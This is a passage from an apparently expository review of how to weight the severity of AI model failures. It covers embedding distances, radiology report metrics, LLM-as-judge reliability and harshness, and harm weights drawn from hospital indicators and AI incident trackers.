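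Vasudevan and colleagues then turned 68 of the major mistakes into a separate test. The best of the newer models they tried got 42 right. They found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes first. Hierarchy distance is still used to measure severity, though *Hier-COS* (2025) repeats the warning that an average over mistakes needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

### Distance between texts

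Free text has no tree of labels, so evaluators often use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

**cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)**

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, which an evaluator can use as the severity.

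Embeddings can recognize agreement that word matching would miss. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), an embedding model trained on medical text gave "arm" and "upper extremity" a similarity of 0.90. But the score depends heavily on the model. "Renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation, "RCC", scored 0.74 with the medical model and 0.25 and 0.06 with two general ones. The same correct answer would therefore look nearly right with one model and completely wrong with another. The researchers chose the medical model because its similarities matched what they knew the terms to mean. This was sensible, but it built their own judgment of which differences matter into the formula.

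Distance measures of this kind are known to handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. If severity were one minus the similarity, the harmless change of emphasis would be rated twice as severe as the reversal of meaning. Dropping the "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" could likewise add little to the severity score.

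This seems to happen because embeddings mostly capture the topic, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports much better results on negation tests after extra training on contrasting sentences, with little loss on general tests. But this training fixes only the problem with negation, and someone had to know to look for that problem first.

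Embedding models also often misjudge the distance between quantities. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on short phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". They checked how often the similarities correctly showed which of two quantities was closer to a third. Guessing would get 50% right, the average model got 68%, and the best got 75%. Two widely used models placed 2.5 kilograms closer to 7.5 kilograms than to 3, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. Newer and larger models were not clearly better. Reweighting the embeddings to bring out any hidden information about size improved the results only slightly.

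A dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg differs by one character, so neither comparing embeddings nor counting changed characters is likely to mark it as a serious error. A program that divided one dose by the other would find the factor of ten, but not the severity. Ten times the usual dose of vitamin C rarely does much harm, while ten times the usual dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause fatal bleeding. The evaluator would also need to know how dangerous each drug is, which can't be computed from the distance between the two answers.

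*WER is Unaware* (2025) tested text distances more directly, by comparing many of them with labels for the clinical risk of each transcription error in conversations with patients. Most measures gave dangerous and safe errors similar scores. Measures based on learned meaning did best, followed by counts of edited words or characters, and counts of shared phrases did worst, but no family of measures reliably reflected clinical impact. An evaluator could weight each wrong character by severity, but a person or a model judge would have to decide how severe each one is.

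### Distances fitted to radiologists' judgments

Researchers can instead learn the distance from examples that experts have labeled for harm. This work is most advanced in radiology, because a model's report on an X-ray can be compared with a radiologist's. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) provides the labels that most of this work uses. It pairs the radiologist's report for each of 50 chest X-ray studies with four similar reports from an archive. Six radiologists counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each of the 200 archive reports.

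Yu and colleagues used these counts to build RadCliQ, a formula that combines several simpler distances to predict the total number of errors in a report. A trivial error therefore counted as much as a dangerous one. An early version started from 1.64 errors, then subtracted 0.56 for each standard deviation above average in word overlap with the reference and 0.53 for each standard deviation above average in overlap of clinical findings. On 40 reports kept out of the fitting, RadCliQ reached a Kendall's tau of 0.615 with the radiologists, according to *FineRadScore* (2024). Ignoring ties, this means that the formula and the radiologists put about 81% of pairs of reports in the same order.

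That result is less impressive than it sounds, because long reports about complicated patients contain more errors, and a distance can correlate with error counts for this reason without detecting any particular mistake. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found that report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with the error counts when all 200 reports are pooled. They therefore compared only reports on the same X-ray. BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, identified the report with fewer errors 57.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. CRIMSON, a newer metric that uses a language model to find the errors, did so 76.9% of the time.

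*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) also grades the errors it finds. It gives each missed or invented finding a weight of 1 if urgent, 0.5 if not urgent but still something that should change the patient's care, 0.25 if minor, and 0 if expected or harmless. On four groups of 50 ReXVal reports, the unweighted error count had a tau of 0.72 to 0.74 with the radiologists' count of significant errors. Weighting raised this to between 0.77 and 0.80.

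The CRIMSON team also assembled 30 difficult cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank the reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, RadCliQ 8 and BERTScore 6. Because the same team built the metric and the test, the perfect score deserves some caution, but the two older distance measures did badly enough that their results still matter.

The strongest recent results come from *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026). The method uses a language model to split both reports into individual findings, match them, and grade each difference by how urgently a doctor would need to act. It then counts the errors graded above "routine", the lowest grade, and separately counts all errors. The table compares RadMatch's agreement with radiologists to the radiologists' agreement with one another, both measured by Kendall's tau. The CT reports come from a new set of 300 that Corbière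 and colleagues built.

| Reports and errors counted | RadMatch with radiologists | Radiologists with one another |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal chest X-rays, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Body CT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Body CT, significant errors only | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The ReXVal figure pools all 200 reports, so length may account for some of it. On two other sets of chest X-ray reports, RadMatch reached 0.52 and 0.63 for significant errors, better than the earlier metrics in the comparison. RadMatch is still a distance in that it compares a report with a reference, but a language model now reads and grades.

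### The labels' reliability carries over

On significant errors, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists is slightly higher than the radiologists' agreement with one another, mostly because the radiologists agree so little. On the CT reports, tau between radiologists falls from 0.69 for all errors to 0.40 for significant ones, so they find many of the same errors but disagree about which ones matter. Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant errors that were all meant to be significant, yet of the errors the radiologists logged, they rated only 29% as significant.

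Unreliable labels also limit what a test of the metric can show. If two raters have an ordinary correlation of r because each adds independent noise to the true severity, a perfect metric would correlate with either of them at only √r, or about 0.63 when r is 0.40. Kendall's tau behaves somewhat differently, but noise lowers it too. If the raters share a mistake, a metric that reproduces the mistake can score higher than one that measures the harm correctly.

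Other radiology studies suggest that the CT figure isn't an outlier. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists who sorted generated reports into risk categories agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.446. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a report in which one radiologist found a critical error, another found a clinically insignificant omission, and a third found nothing to change.

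*ReEvalMed* (2025) adds that ReXVal records how many errors the radiologists considered significant but not why. A metric fitted to those counts can't distinguish a sound medical reason from one radiologist's habit. Translation metrics trained on MQM ratings likewise depend on the quality of those ratings. A fitted formula returns the same severity every time, which hides the disagreement in the labels. Labels from another panel could have produced a different formula that was just as repeatable.

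Labels of this kind don't determine what the weights should be either. The target in CRIMSON's ReXVal test is a count in which every significant error adds one. The higher correlation therefore supports giving less weight to trivial errors, but it can't show how much worse an urgent error is than a minor one. Baharoon and colleagues list a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill quickly, as an example of an urgent finding, and an extra rib in the neck as an example of a minor one. Under their weights, missing four such ribs carries the same penalty as missing one tension pneumothorax.

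## Models rating the severity of failures

Unlike RadMatch and CRIMSON, a model judge can work without a reference answer. It takes a failure and a rubric and returns a severity level, so it can grade a counseling session or an agent's actions, which have no single correct version for a formula to compare them with.

A judge can also grade every failure, while experts often have time for only a sample, which can miss severe failures because they are rare. If experts graded a random five of Model B's 30 failures, they would miss all four severe ones 46% of the time. The same judge can apply one rubric to every model in a comparison, whereas human panels change from study to study.

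*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of having a model grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. The simplest, a single prompt with the whole rubric, worked best and cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline model graders. In several cases it was at least as accurate as people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the comparison with people was a small pilot, and people without expert training are a low standard for judging medical harm.

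There is also evidence that model judges can agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how models respond to people in crisis. Three judges voted on yes-or-no criteria, and their majority verdict had an average kappa of 0.73 with three licensed clinicians, whose kappa with one another was 0.64. The researchers don't conclude that the judges are more expert, because a vote of three averages out noise that remains in one clinician's labels.

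### A jury of models and a second panel of doctors

The best evidence for judges that use a graded scale comes from a large public hospital in South Africa. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), two-person specialist panels diagnosed 300 patients from their records. Each patient's panel then scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four points, including patient safety. On that point, 1 means that acting on the diagnosis would probably cause critical harm, and 5 means minimal risk.

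A jury of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the same 300 diagnoses, and a second human panel scored 30 of them. Both the jury and the second panel saw the model's output and the first panel's answer, but not the patients' records. The second panel also saw the first panel's reasoning. The table shows how closely each agreed with the first panel.

| Score | Rank correlation, jury | Rank correlation, second panel | Weighted kappa, jury | Weighted kappa, second panel |
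|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury did better in all eight comparisons, but its lead on patient safety is uncertain. With only 30 cases, a rank correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes the jury's 0.52. The two also have nearly equal weighted kappas on patient safety.

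The two measures differ because the jury scored about one point lower than the panels on average. This harshness affects kappa but not rank correlation, since taking a point off every score leaves the order unchanged. So the jury was good at ordering diagnoses by danger but no better than the second panel at deciding each one's level, which is what the severity weight depends on.

Some of the disagreement may come from the first panel's errors, because a judge that compares answers with an expert's will rate a correct answer as dangerous when the expert is wrong. The hospital's most senior doctors re-examined 20 cases in which the panel and the models differed most. Nine of the ten models tested scored better than the original panel against the senior doctors' diagnoses. However, the jury did this scoring too, and the cases were not a random sample.

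### Building a judge

A model's severity ratings depend most on its prompt. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models acting as counselors. The judge's prompt defines one harmful pattern, such as making a client dependent on the counselor, and gives an example of it. The prompt then provides the conversation so far, the reply to grade, and a five-level scale written for that pattern. The judge must return a level and its reasons in a fixed format. A person can use the reasons to check a disputed grade, although they don't necessarily describe how the judge arrived at it.

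Without a rubric, model judges may hardly agree on severity. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models grade how much it would matter if a medical note left out particular details. Two models without a rubric reached a kappa of 0.18, and two with a rubric reached 0.66. The pair of models and the set of details also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the rubric alone. The rubric did change the grades, however. One family of models graded more severely once it had the rubric, and its new grades agreed with its earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.39.

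A judge shouldn't know which model produced a failure, and preferably shouldn't grade its own outputs, because it might favor them. Bassett and colleagues hid the models' identities but let jurors score their own diagnoses. They found no sign of favoritism, so the risk may be small when the judge has a reference answer to compare with. Excluding a model from judging itself is still an easy precaution.

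Evaluators who use several judges can average their scores, as Bassett and colleagues did, take a majority vote, or use a tie-breaker. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a tie-breaker in *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. Two judges from different companies tried to refute each of 5,898 suspected errors, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Only 618 errors survived. In the companion study, the researchers took the lower grade when judges disagreed about severity. This means fewer failures are rated too severely, but like NOHARM's unanimity rule, it also downgrades some failures that really are severe.

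A jury of models doesn't always do better than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and the jury's majority vote reached 0.74. The vote is still useful when an evaluator doesn't know in advance which judge is best. The jury's agreement with people ranged from 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another, so a jury can be unreliable on one criterion even when its average agreement is good. Models with similar training often make the same mistakes, so the Spearman–Brown formula can overstate how much extra judges improve reliability.

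A model could also write the rubric. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models to write their own criteria for dialogue, summaries and other texts, and then to score with them. The models usually produced sensible criteria, most of which matched ones people had written. Each model scored fairly consistently with its own rubric, but agreed less with the other models and with human scores.

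The models did worst on biomedical summaries. Even with human-written rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and below 0.3 for these summaries. The rubrics measured quality rather than harm, and the models are now old. But consistency is poor evidence for a rubric when the same model writes and applies it, because a model that overlooks a danger when writing the rubric will probably overlook it again when grading.

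### Expected severity instead of the top choice

A language model used as a judge normally returns only the severity level it considers most likely, but it first assigns a probability to each possible answer. Those probabilities show how close the decision was. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) uses them to grade mistakes in optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. The standard measure, the character error rate (CER), is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. A harmless typo therefore counts as much as a wrong letter that changes someone's name.

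Their judge places each mistake on a five-level scale according to how hard it would be for a reader to notice and repair. The bottom level is cosmetic, and the top level is text that reads perfectly but is false. The levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the severity is the average of these values weighted by the judge's probabilities:

**severity = 0 × p₀ + 0.25 × p₁ + 0.5 × p₂ + 0.75 × p₃ + 1 × p₄**

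Here p₀ to p₄ are the probabilities of the five levels, scaled to add up to 1. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to the second level and 40% to the third, its top choice has a severity of 0.25, but the expected severity is 0.35.

Nguyen and Zang work through a line of 35 characters with six mistakes, which gives a character error rate of 6 ÷ 35, or 0.171. A wrong capital and an added space each have a severity of zero. One wrong word accounts for three of the mistakes and most of the severity, and a missing space accounts for the remaining severity. The severities add up to 1.90, so the severity-weighted rate is 1.90 ÷ 35, or 0.054.

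The method works well for finding the worst mistakes. When mistakes were sorted by its severity ratings, the first 10% of the list contained 81% to 92% of the damage it would have contained if sorted by readers' ratings. In Vietnamese and Chinese, the full probabilities also matched readers' ratings better than the top choice did. For scoring a whole transcription, however, a plain error rate that ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation did as well or better. In English, its rank correlation with readers' ratings was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the severity-weighted rate.

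The formula also assumes that the five levels are equally far apart, which again turns grades into weights without support. A safety evaluation can replace the level values with its own severity weights. Suppose a judge gives a failure a 10% chance of being mild, 55% of being moderate and 35% of being severe. With weights of 1:8:24, the most likely grade, moderate, has a weight of 8, but the expected weight is 0.1 + 4.4 + 8.4 = 12.9.

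With weights this steep, small probabilities have a large effect. If the judge gave each of Model A's 60 mild failures a 2% chance of being severe, their weighted total would be about 88 instead of 60. That total is right only if about one in fifty such failures is severe, so the evaluator has to check the probabilities against expert grades. Expected levels also don't help if the judge gives the correct level almost no probability.

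### Errors that models and people rank differently

Model judges can also agree with each other about severity but disagree with people. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students in China and several models to score picture captions from 0 to 100. Each caption had one error, in a person's gender, age, clothing color or clothing type. The table gives the estimated scores when raters could see the picture, with lower scores for worse errors.

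| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Color | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People judged errors of gender and color to be much worse than the other two types. GPT-4o also rated gender errors worst, but it rated color errors no worse than age errors. Two text-only models from DeepSeek did the same when they compared each caption with a correct one. Only Doubao, from ByteDance, ranked the error types in the same order as people over the whole experiment, but it separated them less clearly. Sun and colleagues suggest that models learn social norms about gender from text but lack the visual perception that makes people notice a wrong color.

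These scores measure how bad a caption seems, not how much harm it causes, and the main experiment used only eight pictures. People's rankings can also vary. In an earlier study with a slightly different design, people rated color errors worse than gender errors. Still, three of the four models ranked color errors lower than people did, so a majority vote among the models would have repeated the mistake.

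### High agreement with the top level wrong

Owiredu-Ashley reports some of the highest agreement figures for judges, but also a complete failure at the top of the scale. The scale rates agents' actions by whether they can be undone, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give someone new access. Level 6, the highest, is for a chain of completed harmful actions that get worse with each step. A program worked out the correct levels from the agents' records, and three judges graded plain descriptions of 188 runs.

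The judges' weighted kappas with the program were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.97, but all three rated every level 6 run as level 4. They identified the worst single action but missed the escalation, even though the rubric described it. The published rates imply that there were only about three such runs, too few to lower kappa much. Asking the judges separately whether a later action made an earlier one worse might help. On other runs, the judges tended to rate severity slightly too high, often by treating a harmless action that reached an outsider as harmful.

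The clinical-note studies show how uncertain a top grade can be. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team graded 20 facts with the same three-level rubric as the judges, without seeing their grades. The two sets of grades matched for 14 facts and never differed by more than one level, and the weighted kappa was 0.63. But the physician agreed with only three of the judges' seven critical grades. With weights of 8 for the middle level and 24 for the top level, those seven facts would total 168 by the judges' grades and 104 by the physician's.

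With a sample of only seven, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 75%. It's also unclear whether judges generally overrate severity. When the same physician regraded 20 errors that the judges had found in real scribes' notes, 16 grades matched and four were higher than the judges'. But the result from the seven does show that judges can have a respectable kappa even when a doctor would reject most of their top-level grades.

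In counseling, the judge's overall agreement with experts was only modestly better than chance. Two experts labeled 100 of Lee and colleagues' dialogues as harmful or not, and the judge's grade counted as "harmful" if it was 2 or higher out of 5. After the researchers dropped dialogues with a neutral verdict, the judge agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, depending on the comparison. But both experts called most of the dialogues harmful, so random labels with the same totals would have agreed 66% to 80% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

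The published percentages also show that the judge often mistook harmless dialogues for harmful ones. It graded as harmful five of the nine dialogues that one expert called harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the other did. For each type of harm, experts also compared example replies at levels 2, 3 and 4 and judged the level 4 reply the worst. This supports the order of those levels, but it doesn't show how often the judge picks the right level or how much each level should count. A second judge from another company agreed with the first on only 41% to 62% of the replies, depending on the model that wrote them. Both judges were small, inexpensive models, and better ones may agree more.

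In all three studies, agreement depends mostly on the common cases, so it can be high even when a judge misgrades the rare cases that can make up most of a weighted total. Suppose a judge grades the 100 failures of Models A and B, and its only errors are calling all four severe ones moderate. It agrees with the correct grades 96% of the time, and its quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.91. But under weights of 1:8:24, its errors lower Model B's total from 164 to 100, so it drops below Model A's 140.

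For the top severity level, an evaluator should therefore report both the share of truly severe failures that the judge grades as severe and the share of its "severe" grades that experts confirm. Experts can usually regrade every failure the judge calls severe, because there are few of them. This corrects the grades that were too high, but finding the severe failures the judge missed requires a random sample of the remaining failures. Even if experts check 100 of those and find none severe, the true share could be as high as 3%, or 30 in 1,000.

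### Failures that the judge doesn't notice

A judge often has to find a failure before grading it, and judges are bad at detecting missing information. Fox and colleagues took medical notes that matched their consultations and made flawed copies by removing, adding or changing one fact. They then compared the scores that eight versions of a judge gave to each flawed note and its original. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed. Ties counted as half, and chance was 50%. The best version reached 68% when the missing fact was critical.

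This is a serious problem for severity weighting in medicine, since most of the models' severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A failure the judge doesn't notice effectively gets a weight of zero, whatever weight the rubric assigns to it.

Changing the wording of the prompt or asking several times hardly helped. The model did better when it listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one, but it still missed most omissions. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the clean ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 37% and 6.2%. These figures aren't a fixed limit, because the original judges couldn't reason before answering and a different model did somewhat better on single notes.

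A list of facts helps because it shows the judge what to look for. This is consistent with Dev and colleagues' finding that splitting a rubric into smaller criteria made grading worse, since their criteria divided up a judgment about text that was already there. NOHARM's grader also works from a list, and it was too strict about omissions rather than overlooking them.

### Harshness and changes of version

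LLM judges also differ in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this in an audit of essay scoring, fixing the main hypotheses and tests before collecting data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would have missed this difference.

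Trained people differ much less than model judges do. On four sets of English essays, the harshest and most lenient of eleven model judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of a larger group with a single pair exaggerates the difference, but on a matched measure the model judges' scores still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Asking a model judge to score an essay again made its average score more stable but not much more accurate.

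A new version of a judge can be much harsher or more lenient than the old one. All five version changes in the audit shifted scores by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. One judge became unavailable during the study. If a developer's new model gets a better safety score than last year's, the improvement may come from a change in the judge rather than a safer model.

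The instructions also affect how harshly a model judges. In their study of scribes, Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same suspected errors with either a strict or a lenient standard of proof. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict standard and 79.0% under the lenient one. Under the strict standard, one model on its own found errors in 54.8% of the sampled notes and another in 27.8%. A failure rate from a model judge means little unless the evaluator also publishes the prompt and model version.

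Sunkavalli also tested whether harshness distorts a leaderboard that ranks judges by their agreement with human scores, and found no demonstrable effect. Correcting for harshness made 16 pairs of judges swap places, but the largest change in agreement behind a swap was 0.029, and chance alone could produce changes of up to 0.107. The test could detect only large effects, so smaller ones remain possible.

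Despite this null result, a harsh judge can still change how the models under test rank. Taking the same number of points off every essay leaves the order of the averages unchanged, but rating failures one level more severe can reverse the order of weighted totals. Suppose a harsh judge calls half of each model's moderate failures severe. Model A has more moderate failures, so its total rises from 140 to 220 while Model B's rises from 164 to 212, and B now looks safer.

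The usual remedy is to have people score a set of anchor cases, then adjust the judge's scores by the average difference between its scores and theirs. This reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160 with 100 anchor essays, and to 167 with ten. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which no fixed correction can remove. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

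Anchor cases also help detect a change of version. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A safety evaluation would need anchors at every severity level, because a sample of mostly mild failures could miss a change that affects only the severe ones.

Correcting the average score can also leave few failures rated as severe. Bassett and colleagues fitted a rising curve that predicted the expert panel's score from each juror's score, which removed the jury's average harshness. The share of each model's results below the threshold for severe risk fell from between 10% and 18% to about 2% or less. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers raised the threshold by only half a point, while the scores rose by about a full point.

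The rest probably reflects how such curves work. When a juror gives the lowest score, the panel sometimes agrees and sometimes gives a much milder one, and the curve replaces the juror's score with something close to the average of the panel's scores in those cases. The corrected scores are accurate on average but almost never extreme. An evaluator can avoid this by correcting the weight instead of the level. If experts confirm three of a judge's seven "severe" grades and call the other four moderate, each "severe" grade from that judge should count (3 × 24 + 4 × 8) ÷ 7, or about 15, instead of 24. Seven cases are too few to set a weight, but the same calculation works with a few hundred.

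## Weights taken from the costs of real incidents

Records of real incidents might show whether a severe failure is as bad as 5 mild ones or 500, which a ranking by experts, formulas or model judges doesn't show. Most people mean deaths, injuries and lost money when they call a failure severe, and these are measured on a ratio scale. If one kind of failure costs its victims $200 on average and another costs them $20,000, the second should count 100 times as much, and nobody has to decide where "moderate" ends and "severe" begins.

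Researchers can also use outcomes to correct raters' judgments. A cardiologist who grades a drug error as severe is partly predicting how it will affect patients, and following enough patients can show whether that prediction was right.

### How harm weights for hospitals work

The most developed example is Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90), a measure for US hospitals that combines ten kinds of harmful event, such as pressure ulcers, blood clots after surgery and falls that break a bone. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains it, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, uses it in programs that tie hospitals' pay to quality. Early versions counted every event the same, so the most common events dominated the score.

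Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, describe the weights that replaced equal counting. Clinicians first listed the bad outcomes that could follow each event. The researchers then used Medicare claims for 6.5 million patients to compare people who had suffered the event with similar people who hadn't. The difference between the groups is the excess harm, which matters because some surgical patients die whether or not anything goes wrong, and those deaths shouldn't count against the event.

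Each outcome also has a disutility, a number from 0 for no loss to 1 for death. The harm weight is the sum over all the outcomes:

**harm weight = (excess₁ × disutility₁) + (excess₂ × disutility₂) + …**

The table works this out for respiratory failure after surgery.

| Outcome | Excess per event | Disutility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 180 days | 0.1861 | 1 | 0.1861 |
| Tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) | 0.1399 | 0.114 | 0.0159 |
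| Nursing facility stay of 26 days or more | 0.0626 | 0.25 | 0.0157 |
| Extra days in hospital | 7.13 | 0.0003 per day | 0.0021 |
| Days in a nursing facility | 4.75 | 0.0002 per day | 0.0009 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.0517 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The products add up to about 0.221, slightly below the official weight of 0.2219, probably because the published disutilities are rounded. One respiratory failure therefore counts a little more than a fifth as much as a death, and extra deaths make up 84% of the weight. AHRQ's *Quality Indicator User Guide* (2024) calls the multiplier "utility weights (1–disutility)", which, taken literally, would give a death a weight of zero. To reproduce the published figures, one has to multiply by the disutilities themselves.

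The last step brings in volume. In AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), respiratory failure makes up 0.1952 of all the events, and 0.2219 × 0.1952 is 0.0433. The same products for all ten events add up to 0.2013, so respiratory failure gets 0.0433 ÷ 0.2013, or 21.5% of the total weight. A hospital with twice the expected number of respiratory failures and an average record otherwise would score about 1.22, where 1 is average. (AHRQ also pulls the results of small hospitals toward the average, because a few events can distort them.)

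An AI safety score would need only the harm weight. PSI 90 also weights by volume because it averages ratios of observed to expected events, and those ratios leave out the number of events. The weighted total for Models A and B already multiplies each weight by a count, so adding volume would count frequency twice.

Harm weights changed the hospital score considerably. With the same event definitions and bloodstream infections left out, sepsis after surgery rose from 12.0% to 21.6% of the total weight, and bleeding after surgery fell from 25.7% to 8.5%. Accidental punctures fell from 43.9% to less than 1%, but almost all of that drop came from AHRQ changing the definition. Counting events equally under the new definition would have given them only 0.8%.

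PSI 90's current harm weights run from 0.057 for bleeding to 0.358 for kidney injury that requires dialysis, so the worst event counts about six times as much as the mildest. The same ratio in NOHARM is 24 to 1. A scale that starts with a needless urine test could reasonably be much steeper than PSI 90's, which includes no trivial events.

### The judgment left in PSI 90

The disutilities still depend on opinion. Published research had values for some outcomes. To estimate the rest, the researchers had eight physicians and three nurses rank all the outcomes from best to worst, then fitted a curve that turned ranks into numbers, using the known values as fixed points. They then lowered several results that seemed too high. This is a better way to convert an ordinal scale to a ratio scale than numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3, but the curve can't be more reliable than the few known values it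 is based on.

Zrelak and colleagues tested the weights by randomly changing every disutility by up to 15%, and repeated this a thousand times. More than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. The test is lenient, because random errors partly cancel and a panel of eleven could easily be wrong by more than 15%. A better reason to trust the weights is that deaths dominate many of them. Doubling every disutility except death would raise the weight for respiratory failure only from 0.221 to 0.257.

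The excess harms may partly reflect how sick the patients already were. The comparison adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else, but not for differences that claims data don't record. Some estimates are also odd. For example, patients with kidney injury were 11 percentage points less likely than similar patients to return to hospital within a year, probably because so many had died. The researchers counted this apparent benefit as zero, which seems right.

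The weights also become outdated. The 2025 version still uses harm data from 2012 and 2013. Since 2023, one of the ten events has covered all fractures from falls in hospital. AHRQ still gives it the weight for hip fractures, though it acknowledges that other fractures probably differ.

### What AI incident records contain

PSI 90 depends on a count of events, follow-up of the people affected, and a comparison group. Public records of AI incidents provide hardly any of this.

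The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which indexes harms and near harms from AI systems. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news stories, and the database groups reports of the same event under one incident number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The entries range from an AI scribe that wrote a false claim of drug use into a patient's record to a police officer who tracked a woman with a license-plate reader. Many describe people misusing a tool, which an evaluation wouldn't count as a model failure.

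The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, adds severity grades to these records. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the levels. In an early version, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarized the incident and listed the reported harms. It then graded the harms in a separate request, using only the list, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong grades.

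The tracker provides a model judge's grades on an ordinal scale, based on what journalists happened to write, rather than costs. Mylius also warns that a level 4 privacy harm isn't necessarily as bad as a level 4 physical harm, and the same applies to other levels and types. Anyone who wants to add up the grades must first decide how the types of harm compare.

MIT says that the grades agree with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The site promises an article on this, but MIT's incident timeline still listed it as "forthcoming" in late November 2026. The available evidence is a pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), in which two reviewers graded ten incidents on ten types of harm. The reviewers' weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31, so a model can match that level of agreement and still be unreliable. The comparison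 also favors the models, because the researchers compared each model with the grades the reviewers settled on after discussion, which should contain less noise than either reviewer's own.

In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that the severity ratings for roughly 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. On a five-level scale, two points can be the difference between a moderate harm and a catastrophe.

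Statistics suited to an ordinal scale can still mislead. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from the tracker with concentration indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels. Environmental harm scored highest, and they suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look in setting priorities. But the index is also high when nearly every incident has the lowest grade. By their formula, a type of harm with all its incidents at one level would score 0.462, and environmental harm scored 0.461. Environmental harm ranks last on their simpler measure of how far the grades lean toward the severe end. They caution that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but then it is hard to see why the index should guide priorities.

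### Failures that never reach the record

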